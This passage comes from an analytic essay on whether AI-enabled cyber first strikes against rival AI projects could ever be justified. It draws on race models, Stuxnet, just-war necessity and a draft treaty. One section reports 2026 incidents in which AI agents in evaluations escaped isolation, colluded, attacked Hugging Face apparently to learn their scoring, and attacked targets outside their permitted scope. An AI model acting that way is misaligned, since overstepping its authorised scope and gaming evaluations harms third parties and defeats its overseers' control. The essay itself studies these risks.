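Sabotage also has to come in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with Yudkowsky's 2023 call for countries in an AI moratorium to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His plan assumes that outsiders can monitor progress towards smarter-than-human AI and interrupt it before anyone reaches it. MAIM needs much the same assumption, which is less plausible if progress comes in sudden jumps. IAPS notes that people who want MAIM to work should avoid the strongest security for data centres, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and attack by computer instead of by missile. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

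*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, including defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These measures seem less likely to start a war than such threats, but they wouldn't stop a state determined to race.

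### RAND's model of the race

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid a race because each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

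Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the condition that separates these situations. In their model, published by RAND, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B, which is smaller if going first is an advantage. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AI. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. The first country's expected payoffs are:

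| First country's choice | Second country keeps the normal pace | Second country speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Faster pace | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the other country speeds up, the first country should too, because it will incur c whether or not it does. If the other keeps the normal pace, speeding up is worthwhile only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 7 instead of 6 by speeding up alone but only 5 if both speed up. If c is 3, speeding up alone gives 5 instead of 6, so both can keep the normal pace as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

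Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries gain something from ordinary AI progress. Cooperation is easier when p is high and those gains are large, because a country that cheats can expect years of retaliation. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so nobody can punish the winner. A decisive first strike would also prevent retaliation.

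The model assumes that both countries know the payoffs and agree about the risk, but real governments don't. A country that underestimates c will race even when racing is bad for it. Distrust can also lead a country to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. So persuading governments that the danger is real isn't enough unless they can also check on one another.

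The 2025 model covers only the pace of development, not attacks between countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage, and the result is worse. If the game is played once, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation would give the highest growth. Including the long-run risks of misuse and loss of control in the model can make cooperation possible again.

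### How likely a preventive war is

Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the leading state is a greater source of this risk than the states behind it.

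Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect being first to bring quick, decisive and lasting benefits. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that such benefits are easy to overstate, because armies adapt and major wars are hard to win quickly even with excellent intelligence. Leaders who accept this have less reason to attack. Uncertainty could make an attack more or less likely, since the danger might seem too great to ignore or too vague to justify a war. Nobody has seen a state react to an imminent AGI, so the low estimates depend on judgements about how cautious leaders will be.

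Import AI points out that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. Talk of an AI-enabled first strike would surely be worse, since it would give rivals evidence of both the capability and the intention to use it.

### Stuxnet and the spread of the method

Stuxnet, a malicious program built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of a destructive cyber capability escaping its target. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had created it to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing, though neither government has officially acknowledged this. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and hid the changes from the operators.

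The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that studies nuclear programmes, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010, and that Stuxnet might have been responsible. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence of damage circumstantial and argued that the attack hadn't set the programme back. Even on the more favourable estimate, Stuxnet delayed the programme but didn't end the threat.

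A Belarusian security company found the program in June 2010. By the end of September it had infected about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec, and about 40 percent of them were outside Iran. It did little damage to most of these because its designers had built the destructive part to target the particular equipment used at Natanz. This supports the common argument that a careful attacker can limit the harm if a program spreads.

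But others could reuse the parts that weren't specific to Natanz. Stuxnet exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, and criminals began using the flaw within weeks of the discovery. Microsoft issued a fix in August 2010, but Kaspersky, another security company, still detected attempts to exploit the flaw on more than 19 million computers between November 2013 and June 2014. These detections show that a fix can exist for years without reaching everyone who needs it. They don't measure how many people deliberately copied Stuxnet, because many of the attempts probably came from old worms on neglected machines.

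Iran also responded, with cyberattacks on American banks that a 2013 NSA document, later published by The Intercept, described as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state planning a "clean" cyberattack should expect its own companies to be targets afterward, though the document doesn't show that Iran would otherwise have left the banks alone.

The victim of an AI-enabled attack might recover the malicious code and learn which flaws it exploited, but it wouldn't get the AI that found them. A developer could therefore lose one method and still be the only party able to produce new ones quickly. This makes the spread of attack methods less of a worry than it was with Stuxnet, but only while the model stays secure and competitors remain behind. A victim with a similar model could study the code and find related flaws much faster than Iran could in 2010.

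### Setting a precedent

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, compared the use of Stuxnet with the atomic bombings of August 1945 because someone had used a new kind of weapon that nobody could then get rid of. The comparison raises the question of whether using a weapon once makes later use more likely.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against an opponent that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence can't fully explain this and that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable. If she is right, the first use of nuclear weapons didn't prevent a norm against using them again, and its horror may even have helped create that norm.

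Other scholars question how strong the norm is. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. When both were equally likely to succeed, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, just over half did. The survey covered the public rather than presidents, who might have stronger inhibitions, but it suggests that much of the opposition disappears when nuclear weapons seem more useful.

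The conditions that helped the nuclear norm are mostly missing for cyberattacks. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and kills vast numbers of people, while a cyberattack may look like an accident, and its victims may never learn who was responsible. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans and Russians, agreed that states shouldn't damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

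The most hostile states will probably do what suits them whatever precedent a developer sets, but others may be undecided about whether private companies can attack foreign computers, or whether a feared future capability justifies an attack. An openly declared strike on a rival's AI project would give those states an example to cite. Defensive repair sets a better precedent, especially if the developer reports the flaws it finds to the software's owners.

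### When the system exceeds its orders

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on an assumption behind all of this, that the AI attacks only what its operators choose. Between 11 and 13 July that year, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

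OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the target had been a foreign military laboratory, its government would have had a week to decide how to respond before OpenAI could explain what had happened.

In more controlled tests that AISI reported in September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which compromised software that others rely on. If runs are independent, an operator who ran Astra three times would have about a 65 percent chance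 of at least one such attack.

AISI ran its test entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so a customer using the public version would face a lower risk than 29.2 percent. But a developer planning a first strike would have to switch off at least some of those safeguards, because they exist to stop the model from attacking. AISI's conditions are therefore more realistic for a first strike than they seem. The developer could give the model a narrower task, limit its network access and have people approve each step. These precautions would probably help, but close supervision would reduce some of the speed that made the AI useful for the attack.

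It is also unclear whether better models will be easier to control. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and exceeded its scope more often, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). AISI's Zero Energy results show that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, can break into a difficult network, but they don't show that it would stop there.

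## When first use is necessary

Because a first strike can start a war or harm people far from its target, anyone who proposes one has to show that no less harmful option would work. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar, 2012) lists necessity as one of four conditions that philosophers generally place on self-defence. The defender must face an unjustified threat, have some grounds for putting the victim's interests before the attacker's, use force in proportion to the threat, and use force only if necessary to avert it. Lazar noted that philosophers had written a great deal about the other three conditions. Necessity is probably the hardest of the four to apply to AI, although it looks the simplest.

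### How to apply the test

The test can be written as a procedure:

1. State the threat: who would do what to whom, by when, and on what evidence.
2. List every option, including waiting and combinations of options.
3. Estimate how likely each option is to avert the threat, how much harm it would do, and to whom.
4. Reject first use if a less harmful option would do about as well.

The phrase "about as well" makes the test hard to apply. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that the test would be easy if some alternative achieved everything that war would, since only the harms would need comparing. Usually the alternatives achieve less or carry risks of their own. He therefore treats necessity as a comparative version of proportionality, so a war has to be proportionate in itself and also come out better than the other options.

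Lazar's account allows for uncertainty. The defender judges by the evidence available at the time, and force is necessary only if the extra protection it offers justifies the extra harm it risks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will launch an attack that kills 1,000 people. A warning would cut the chance to 2 percent, while a strike would cut it to 1 percent but kill 20 bystanders. Compared with the warning, the strike prevents ten more expected deaths and causes 20, so it is unnecessary even though it is more likely to prevent the attack. But if the rival's attack would kill 100,000 people, the same one-point difference prevents 1,000 expected deaths, and the strike seems necessary. When the threat is catastrophic, the answer can depend on a difference in probability that nobody can estimate.

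Who suffers the harm also matters. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan considers a victim who can either break an attacker's arm or injure an innocent bystander less severely. The victim should break the arm, because the attacker is responsible for the threat and the bystander isn't. Likewise, a more harmful attack on a reckless rival's own servers could be preferable to a less harmful one that also took down a hospital.

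### The *Caroline* and Article 51

The best-known legal version of the test comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers used the boat to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. A party from the Canadian side crossed into the United States at night, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. An American named Amos Durfee was killed. Britain called the raid self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated this standard in 1842 to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, who accepted the principle but thought the raid had met it.

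Webster also said Britain would have to show that warning the people on board was impractical or useless, that the raiders couldn't wait for daylight or try to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the boat wouldn't have been enough. Under this standard, the attacker has to prove that each gentler option would have failed.

People who accepted the formula still disagreed about the raid. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, describes contemporaries as divided, often along national lines. In 1842 the English lawyer Robert Phillimore stressed that the rebels had been firing on the British frontier day and night and the steamer was supplying them. A late twentieth-century historian concluded that the raid hardly met Webster's requirements. People disagreed even though the rebels' guns and the steamer were in plain sight, so agreement about a rival's secret AI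 project would be much harder to reach.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this allows a state to act before the attack. The UN High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change concluded in 2004 that long-established law does allow it if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel didn't want to rewrite or reinterpret the article to cover more distant threats.

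### Threats that are not yet imminent

Most fears about a rival's AI are about what it may do later. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's formula was too strict, since it permits little more than a reflex. But he also rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger. He would allow a state to strike first when the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. He believed Israel met this standard when it attacked Egypt in 1967. A rival that is only building larger data centres would not justify a first strike under this standard.

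The legal philosopher David Luban objected to preventive war in 2004 mainly because of what would happen if everyone were allowed to wage it. Two rivals that fear each other's future strength would each have a right to attack, and each one's right would make it more dangerous to the other. Evidence about distant threats is also usually ambiguous, so leaders would start wars by mistake. Brookings (2016) gives the competitive mobilisations before the First World War as an example of states hurrying towards force to avoid being surprised. Evans notes in *When is it right to fight?* that the attacking state remains in effect the only judge of whether the threat was real.

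Luban did allow preventive war against a state with a violent record, a militaristic ideology and growing power to do harm. Few AI developers fit this description, and a company about to release something dangerous by accident certainly doesn't.

The strongest defence of preventive force is that imminence matters only because it is a sign that no alternatives are left. If the last chance to stop an attack comes months beforehand, a state that waits until the attack is imminent will act too late. A government, for example, might be able to stop a company from publishing a dangerous open-weight AI model, but nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took a similar view. They would let a state act against an attacker clearly committed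 to an armed attack if waiting would mean losing its last chance to defend itself effectively. Acting early can also do less harm. The UN panel mentions the argument that an early strike could avoid the fallout from a destroyed reactor.

The panel replied that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat isn't imminent. This reply works against most preventive wars, but not against the strongest defence of them, in which the harm is distant but the chance to prevent it will soon pass. That defence shows that a state could be right to act early, but not that states would identify such cases correctly.

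Preventive attacks have a mixed record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that didn't exist. By contrast, Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. These cases are too few to show how often prevention works, but the 2003 invasion shows that leaders can be confident and wrong about whether a threat exists.

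### What "last resort" requires

Necessity is often expressed as the rule that force must be a last resort. Taken literally, this would mean trying everything else first. Walzer objected that nobody can ever know they have reached the last resort, because there is always another meeting or diplomatic note to try, so no war could ever be justified under the literal rule.

The UN panel's version is looser: leaders must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe that none of them would succeed, but they needn't have tried them all. The risk is that leaders will find it reasonable to dismiss options they never wanted to try. In March 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his remaining work would take months. The invasion began within two weeks. The United States had, in a sense, explored inspections, but it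 had poor grounds for concluding that they couldn't establish whether Iraq had banned weapons.

Saunders's position on diplomacy is closer to the literal one. He would try it even when it seems unlikely to work, because not trying guarantees failure and trying has few downsides compared with racing. This is persuasive when the downsides really are small, but talks can give a rival time to finish, and a warning can reveal that someone is watching. Some alternatives to force are also quite harmful. Economic sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship among civilians, so a list that runs from "peaceful" to "military" doesn't necessarily run from least to most harmful.

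A sensible rule would be for the developer to try any alternative that is quick, cheap and reversible, and to reject the others only for a specific reason, recorded at the time. For example, it could reject negotiation because talks would take three weeks and the release is in four days, but not because the other side would never listen, unless someone has asked them.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer thought that in a supreme emergency, a community could break even the rule against deliberately killing innocent people. The danger has to be close and exceptionally horrifying. His example was Britain after the fall of France, when it faced a possible Nazi victory and bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany. He believed that this could have justified bombing German cities, but only until other ways of winning appeared. Britain did most of its bombing of cities after that point, which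 suggests that leaders who adopt an extreme measure in an emergency may keep using it once the emergency is over.

Some critics reject the exception because they think deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong. Others, including the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, ask why only states should have it. If a threatened state may kill innocent people, a threatened movement could claim the same right, which would excuse some terrorism. Defenders of the exception can answer that it is extremely narrow, but the people who invoke it also decide whether it applies.

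A more practical objection is that these attacks often don't work. In 1941, the Butt Report, a British government study, examined photographs from night raids and found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Bombing that inaccurate could hardly have saved Britain. In an article on non-combatant immunity, Lazar examines the more general claim that attacking civilians is never necessary and so never justified, which he notes people had often repeated without exploring in depth. The claim is a fragile basis for protecting civilians, since one clear case in which such an attack worked would refute it.

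Human extinction from AI would be horrifying enough to meet Walzer's second condition. His exception is therefore tempting to anyone who takes extinction seriously, because they have already accepted half the case for it. The rest depends on whether the danger is close and whether the attack would avert it, and the ordinary test already covers both questions.

### A rival about to deploy

Suppose a developer learns that a rival will deploy a new system in two weeks and believes that the result will be catastrophic. It has at least seven options besides waiting:

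| Option | What it needs in order to work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the rival | Evidence that the rival will believe | The rival deploys sooner |
| Negotiate | Something to offer, such as a matching delay | The rival uses the talks to gain time |
| Repair defences | Flaws that people can find and fix in time | Attackers learn from the fixes |
| Give the evidence to a government | A government with power or influence over the rival | The government overreacts or wants the system for itself |
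| Agree a verified joint halt | Inspectors and monitoring already in place | Hidden cheating |
| Have a state disrupt the project without killing anyone | Access to the rival's systems | Retaliation |
| Use the capability destructively | A way to reach every copy of the system | Deaths, war and imitation |

How much a warning or repair would help depends on why the system is dangerous. If the rival is about to lose control of it accidentally, a convincing warning might be enough, because the rival's own staff are in danger too. Repair would help less, because nobody knows what an uncontrolled system would do. If the rival means to attack with it, a warning is less promising and repair would help more. Even then, Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that defenders would fix only a few of the most important flaws in two weeks.

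The developer could also offer to delay its own work if the rival does the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A leader with that much time could delay briefly, without losing its lead, to find out whether its fears were correct.

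A verified joint halt is the best answer to an accident that neither side wants, but nobody could set one up in two weeks. Scher and colleagues propose a system in which governments would have to locate the world's AI chips and move any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. The option of a halt in a crisis therefore depends on what governments did years before. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI before they are certain that it threatens humanity. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. This supports early regulation much better than an early attack, because an attack could itself cause such harm. A developer that spent years lobbying against regulation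 would also be in a poor position to complain that force was the only option left.

The developer could warn the rival, tell a government and start on repairs the same day, and destructive use would have to do better than all of these together. If they failed, a state might still shut the rival's systems down for a few weeks while it investigated. Destruction would be necessary only if it achieved something important that a temporary shutdown didn't. An attacker with enough access to destroy a computer system can usually disable it instead, so destruction mainly adds permanence. But the damage isn't permanent if the rival has a backup in another building, and the Stuxnet attack suggests that even a successful strike may only delay its target.

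First use would meet the criteria if the rival had ignored the warning, no government could act in time, the rival's system couldn't be recalled after deployment, disruption would fail, and a strike would reach every copy while doing far less harm than the system would. Holding back would then mean accepting a preventable catastrophe, and it is hard to see what would be admirable about that. But the developer would need good evidence for each condition within two weeks, and most of that evidence would be inside the rival's company.

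### Where the test strains

The *Caroline*'s attackers could watch supplies arriving on the island, but a developer may not be able to tell when an AI project becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will gain dangerous capabilities, and AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy supports this. A developer who waits for proof may get it only after the last chance to stop the threat. Acting without proof has a different risk, which is that the developer may destroy a harmless project and never find out, because the disaster would not happen whether or not the threat was real.

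Secrecy makes the second step of the procedure unreliable because a small group inside a company can list only the options it knows about. It may not know that a diplomat has a private channel to the rival, or that an intelligence agency already has access to the rival's servers. Saunders accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, but he doesn't want the fear of leaks to override everything else. He would require a specific account, based on current intelligence, of who might learn what. He also suggests asking outsiders about hypothetical cases well in advance, which reveals nothing secret. For example, a developer could ask a foreign ministry today how it would deliver an urgent warning about a foreign AI project.

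No one can prove that an untried option would have failed. If the developer attacks without warning its rival, its officials can always say that the rival would have ignored a warning. Historians still argue about whether alternatives to the atomic bomb would have worked in 1945. Webster put the burden of proof on the attacker, and Saunders adds that independent people should review the case. Both would help, but an independent reviewer can't establish what would have happened either. An alternative that takes little effort to try is therefore worth trying even when it will probably fail, because the attempt replaces a guess with some evidence.

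### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote such a test into a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the development of superintelligence. Article XII lets a member state take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

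Under the article, gentler steps should normally come first, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and can call for sanctions if it wasn't.

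The draft deals with the problem of hindsight by requiring the forbidden activity to be imminent, rather than the disaster. Inspectors can't observe when a system becomes catastrophic, but they can measure how much computation a training run uses, and the treaty would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This test is easier to apply, but it makes the use of force preventive, even though the draft calls it pre-emptive and cites Article 51. The threshold is also far below anything known to be catastrophic. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary chatbot model by 2026 standards, took about four times that much computation. The draft wouldn't permit force over a large run alone, because the work must also be aimed at superintelligence, but judging that aim brings back much of the uncertainty the threshold was supposed to remove.

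The treaty partly addresses the problems of secrecy and untried options. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Whistleblowers get protection and asylum, and inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. A state could try these measures before attacking. But an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Countries outside the treaty wouldn't have agreed to inspections, or to the clause in which members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

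The weakest point is that the gentler steps come first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", because people who fear superintelligence tend to regard nearly every situation involving it as time-sensitive. Some exception is hard to avoid, since visa bans won't stop a system due to start running tonight. But the draft doesn't define an emergency, and the state that wants to attack would be the one to declare it. A narrower exception could require that state to name the hour by which it had to act, give evidence for that deadline, and send a warning unless doing so would defeat the action.

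## Whether someone else would do it anyway

A developer that can't show that first use is necessary may still argue that it would do little harm because someone else would soon do the same. Arms dealers and weapons scientists have long used this replaceability argument, and it is sometimes sound. For example, a locksmith who refuses to explain a trick that anyone can look up in a library doesn't make anyone safer.

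The argument puts the other actor's conduct into the counterfactual baseline, so the developer's own act seems to add little. But "someone else would do it" combines three claims:

- Someone else would do the same thing.
- They would do it as soon.
- They would do it as badly, causing at least as much harm.

People often have evidence for one of these and assume the rest. A developer that wants to disable a foreign data centre may know that another company will be able to do so within a year. This doesn't show that the other company would attack, and the data centre's owner could strengthen its defences in that time. The other company might also do less damage, perhaps by cutting the power for a day instead of destroying the machines.

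Uncertainty about whether someone else would attack weakens the excuse further. Suppose the developer's attack would kill 100 people. Without it, there is a 60 percent chance that someone else would carry out a similar attack and kill 80. The baseline is then 48 expected deaths, so the developer's attack adds 52, which is more than half of the harm even though a rival would probably have attacked.

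This calculation is also correct only if the developer's attack would replace the other one. When a scientist turns down a job designing weapons, someone else takes it, so only one person does the work either way. But one attack usually doesn't replace another. If the other actor goes ahead anyway against a different target, both attacks happen and the developer has added all 100 deaths.

### Glover on making no difference

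The best-known analysis of the argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Some people reject the argument outright, as Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn did in his Nobel lecture when he said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover did not accept this as an absolute rule, because refusing to take part may do nothing for the victims.

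But he thought people who use the argument tend to forget side effects. Joining in makes it easier for others to join in, and refusing may encourage others to refuse, so two acts with the same direct result can have different results overall. One side effect of first use is the precedent it sets. An attack by a well-known company would do more to make such attacks seem acceptable than the same attack by criminals.

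Glover separated the replaceability argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits come to a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so no villager would notice what any one bandit took, but everyone goes as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. None of the bandits is replaceable, because the harm would be smaller if any of them stayed away.

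### The German bomb programme

Judging whether any of the three claims is true requires race intelligence, meaning verified information about how close rivals are to the same capability. In two well-documented cases, talented people with access to secret information badly misjudged how close their rivals were.

Chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Szilárd and other scientists who had fled Hitler supported an American atomic bomb mainly because they feared Germany would get one first. Their case was partly about stopping a worse actor, but it also depended on the belief that someone would build the bomb whatever they did.

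Germany had a uranium project, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed its scarce materials and workers for other weapons. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project about two months later. In its peak year, the project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output. For nearly all of the project, no other country was racing the United States to build a bomb.

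By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that there was no German atomic bomb to deter. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard this from a British colleague that autumn, and in November an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that supported it. Rotblat resigned, the only scientist on the project to leave for this reason. According to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States used it against Japan that August. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

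The decision to start building an atomic bomb was easier to defend than the decision to continue after Germany surrendered. In 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and wrongly dismissing the possibility could have meant losing the war. That reason was gone after May 1945, although people had found others, including the war with Japan.

Soviet spies inside the American atomic bomb project passed on details of the design, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb and test it in 1949. A developer who argues that a rival would get there anyway should exclude any help the rival gets from the developer's own work.

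### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a coming "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, possibly by 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles.

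Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, where he worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. By his account, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The Army and Navy doubted the high forecasts, without much effect. Better evidence arrived quickly after American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviet Union know in a speech that the United States was well ahead. But the United States didn't slow down, and it eventually deployed about 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman.

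The replaceability argument failed in different ways in the two cases. Germany never made a full-scale attempt to build the bomb, so the belief that someone else would build it was false. The Soviet Union did build a large missile force, but several years later than American planners expected. Those years were valuable because governments could have used them to negotiate limits.

Neither programme stopped when its original reason disappeared. By then thousands of people had careers in the programmes, and officials had found new uses for the weapons. A developer that justifies a dangerous project by citing a rival should therefore write down, before it starts, what evidence about the rival would make it stop. This is a more specific version of Saunders's exit strategy.

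These cases can't show how often such fears are wrong, because historians remember them as examples of error. Intelligence has also underestimated rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than the four years it took to match the American atomic bomb. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, mistakenly believing that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but an American who dismissed the possibility of a Soviet one would have been wrong.

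A developer can find out some of what it needs to know about AI rivals more easily than it could learn the state of a secret weapons programme. Large AI projects are hard to hide, governments publish budgets, and AISI runs the same tests on different companies' models. But these sources mostly show a rival's capabilities. Companies and governments that could attack usually don't, so the replaceability argument depends on evidence of what a rival would do with those capabilities.

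A rival that is behind may have reasons to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a strategic model in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the model is right, a leader that assumes its rival would rush ahead may be attributing its own temptation to that rival.

### When learning about a rival makes a race worse

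Better intelligence would have helped in 1942 and 1957 because the truth was reassuring, but the truth isn't always reassuring. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models when learning about rivals reduces the danger and when it increases the danger.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely. The term *η* measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. The first state's chance of winning is

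e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)

Here *m* is decisiveness, which determines how much a small lead matters. Suppose one state's performance is 0.2 higher than the other's. If *m* is 1, the leading state wins 55 percent of the time, so luck matters a lot. If *m* is 20, the leading state wins 98 percent of the time.

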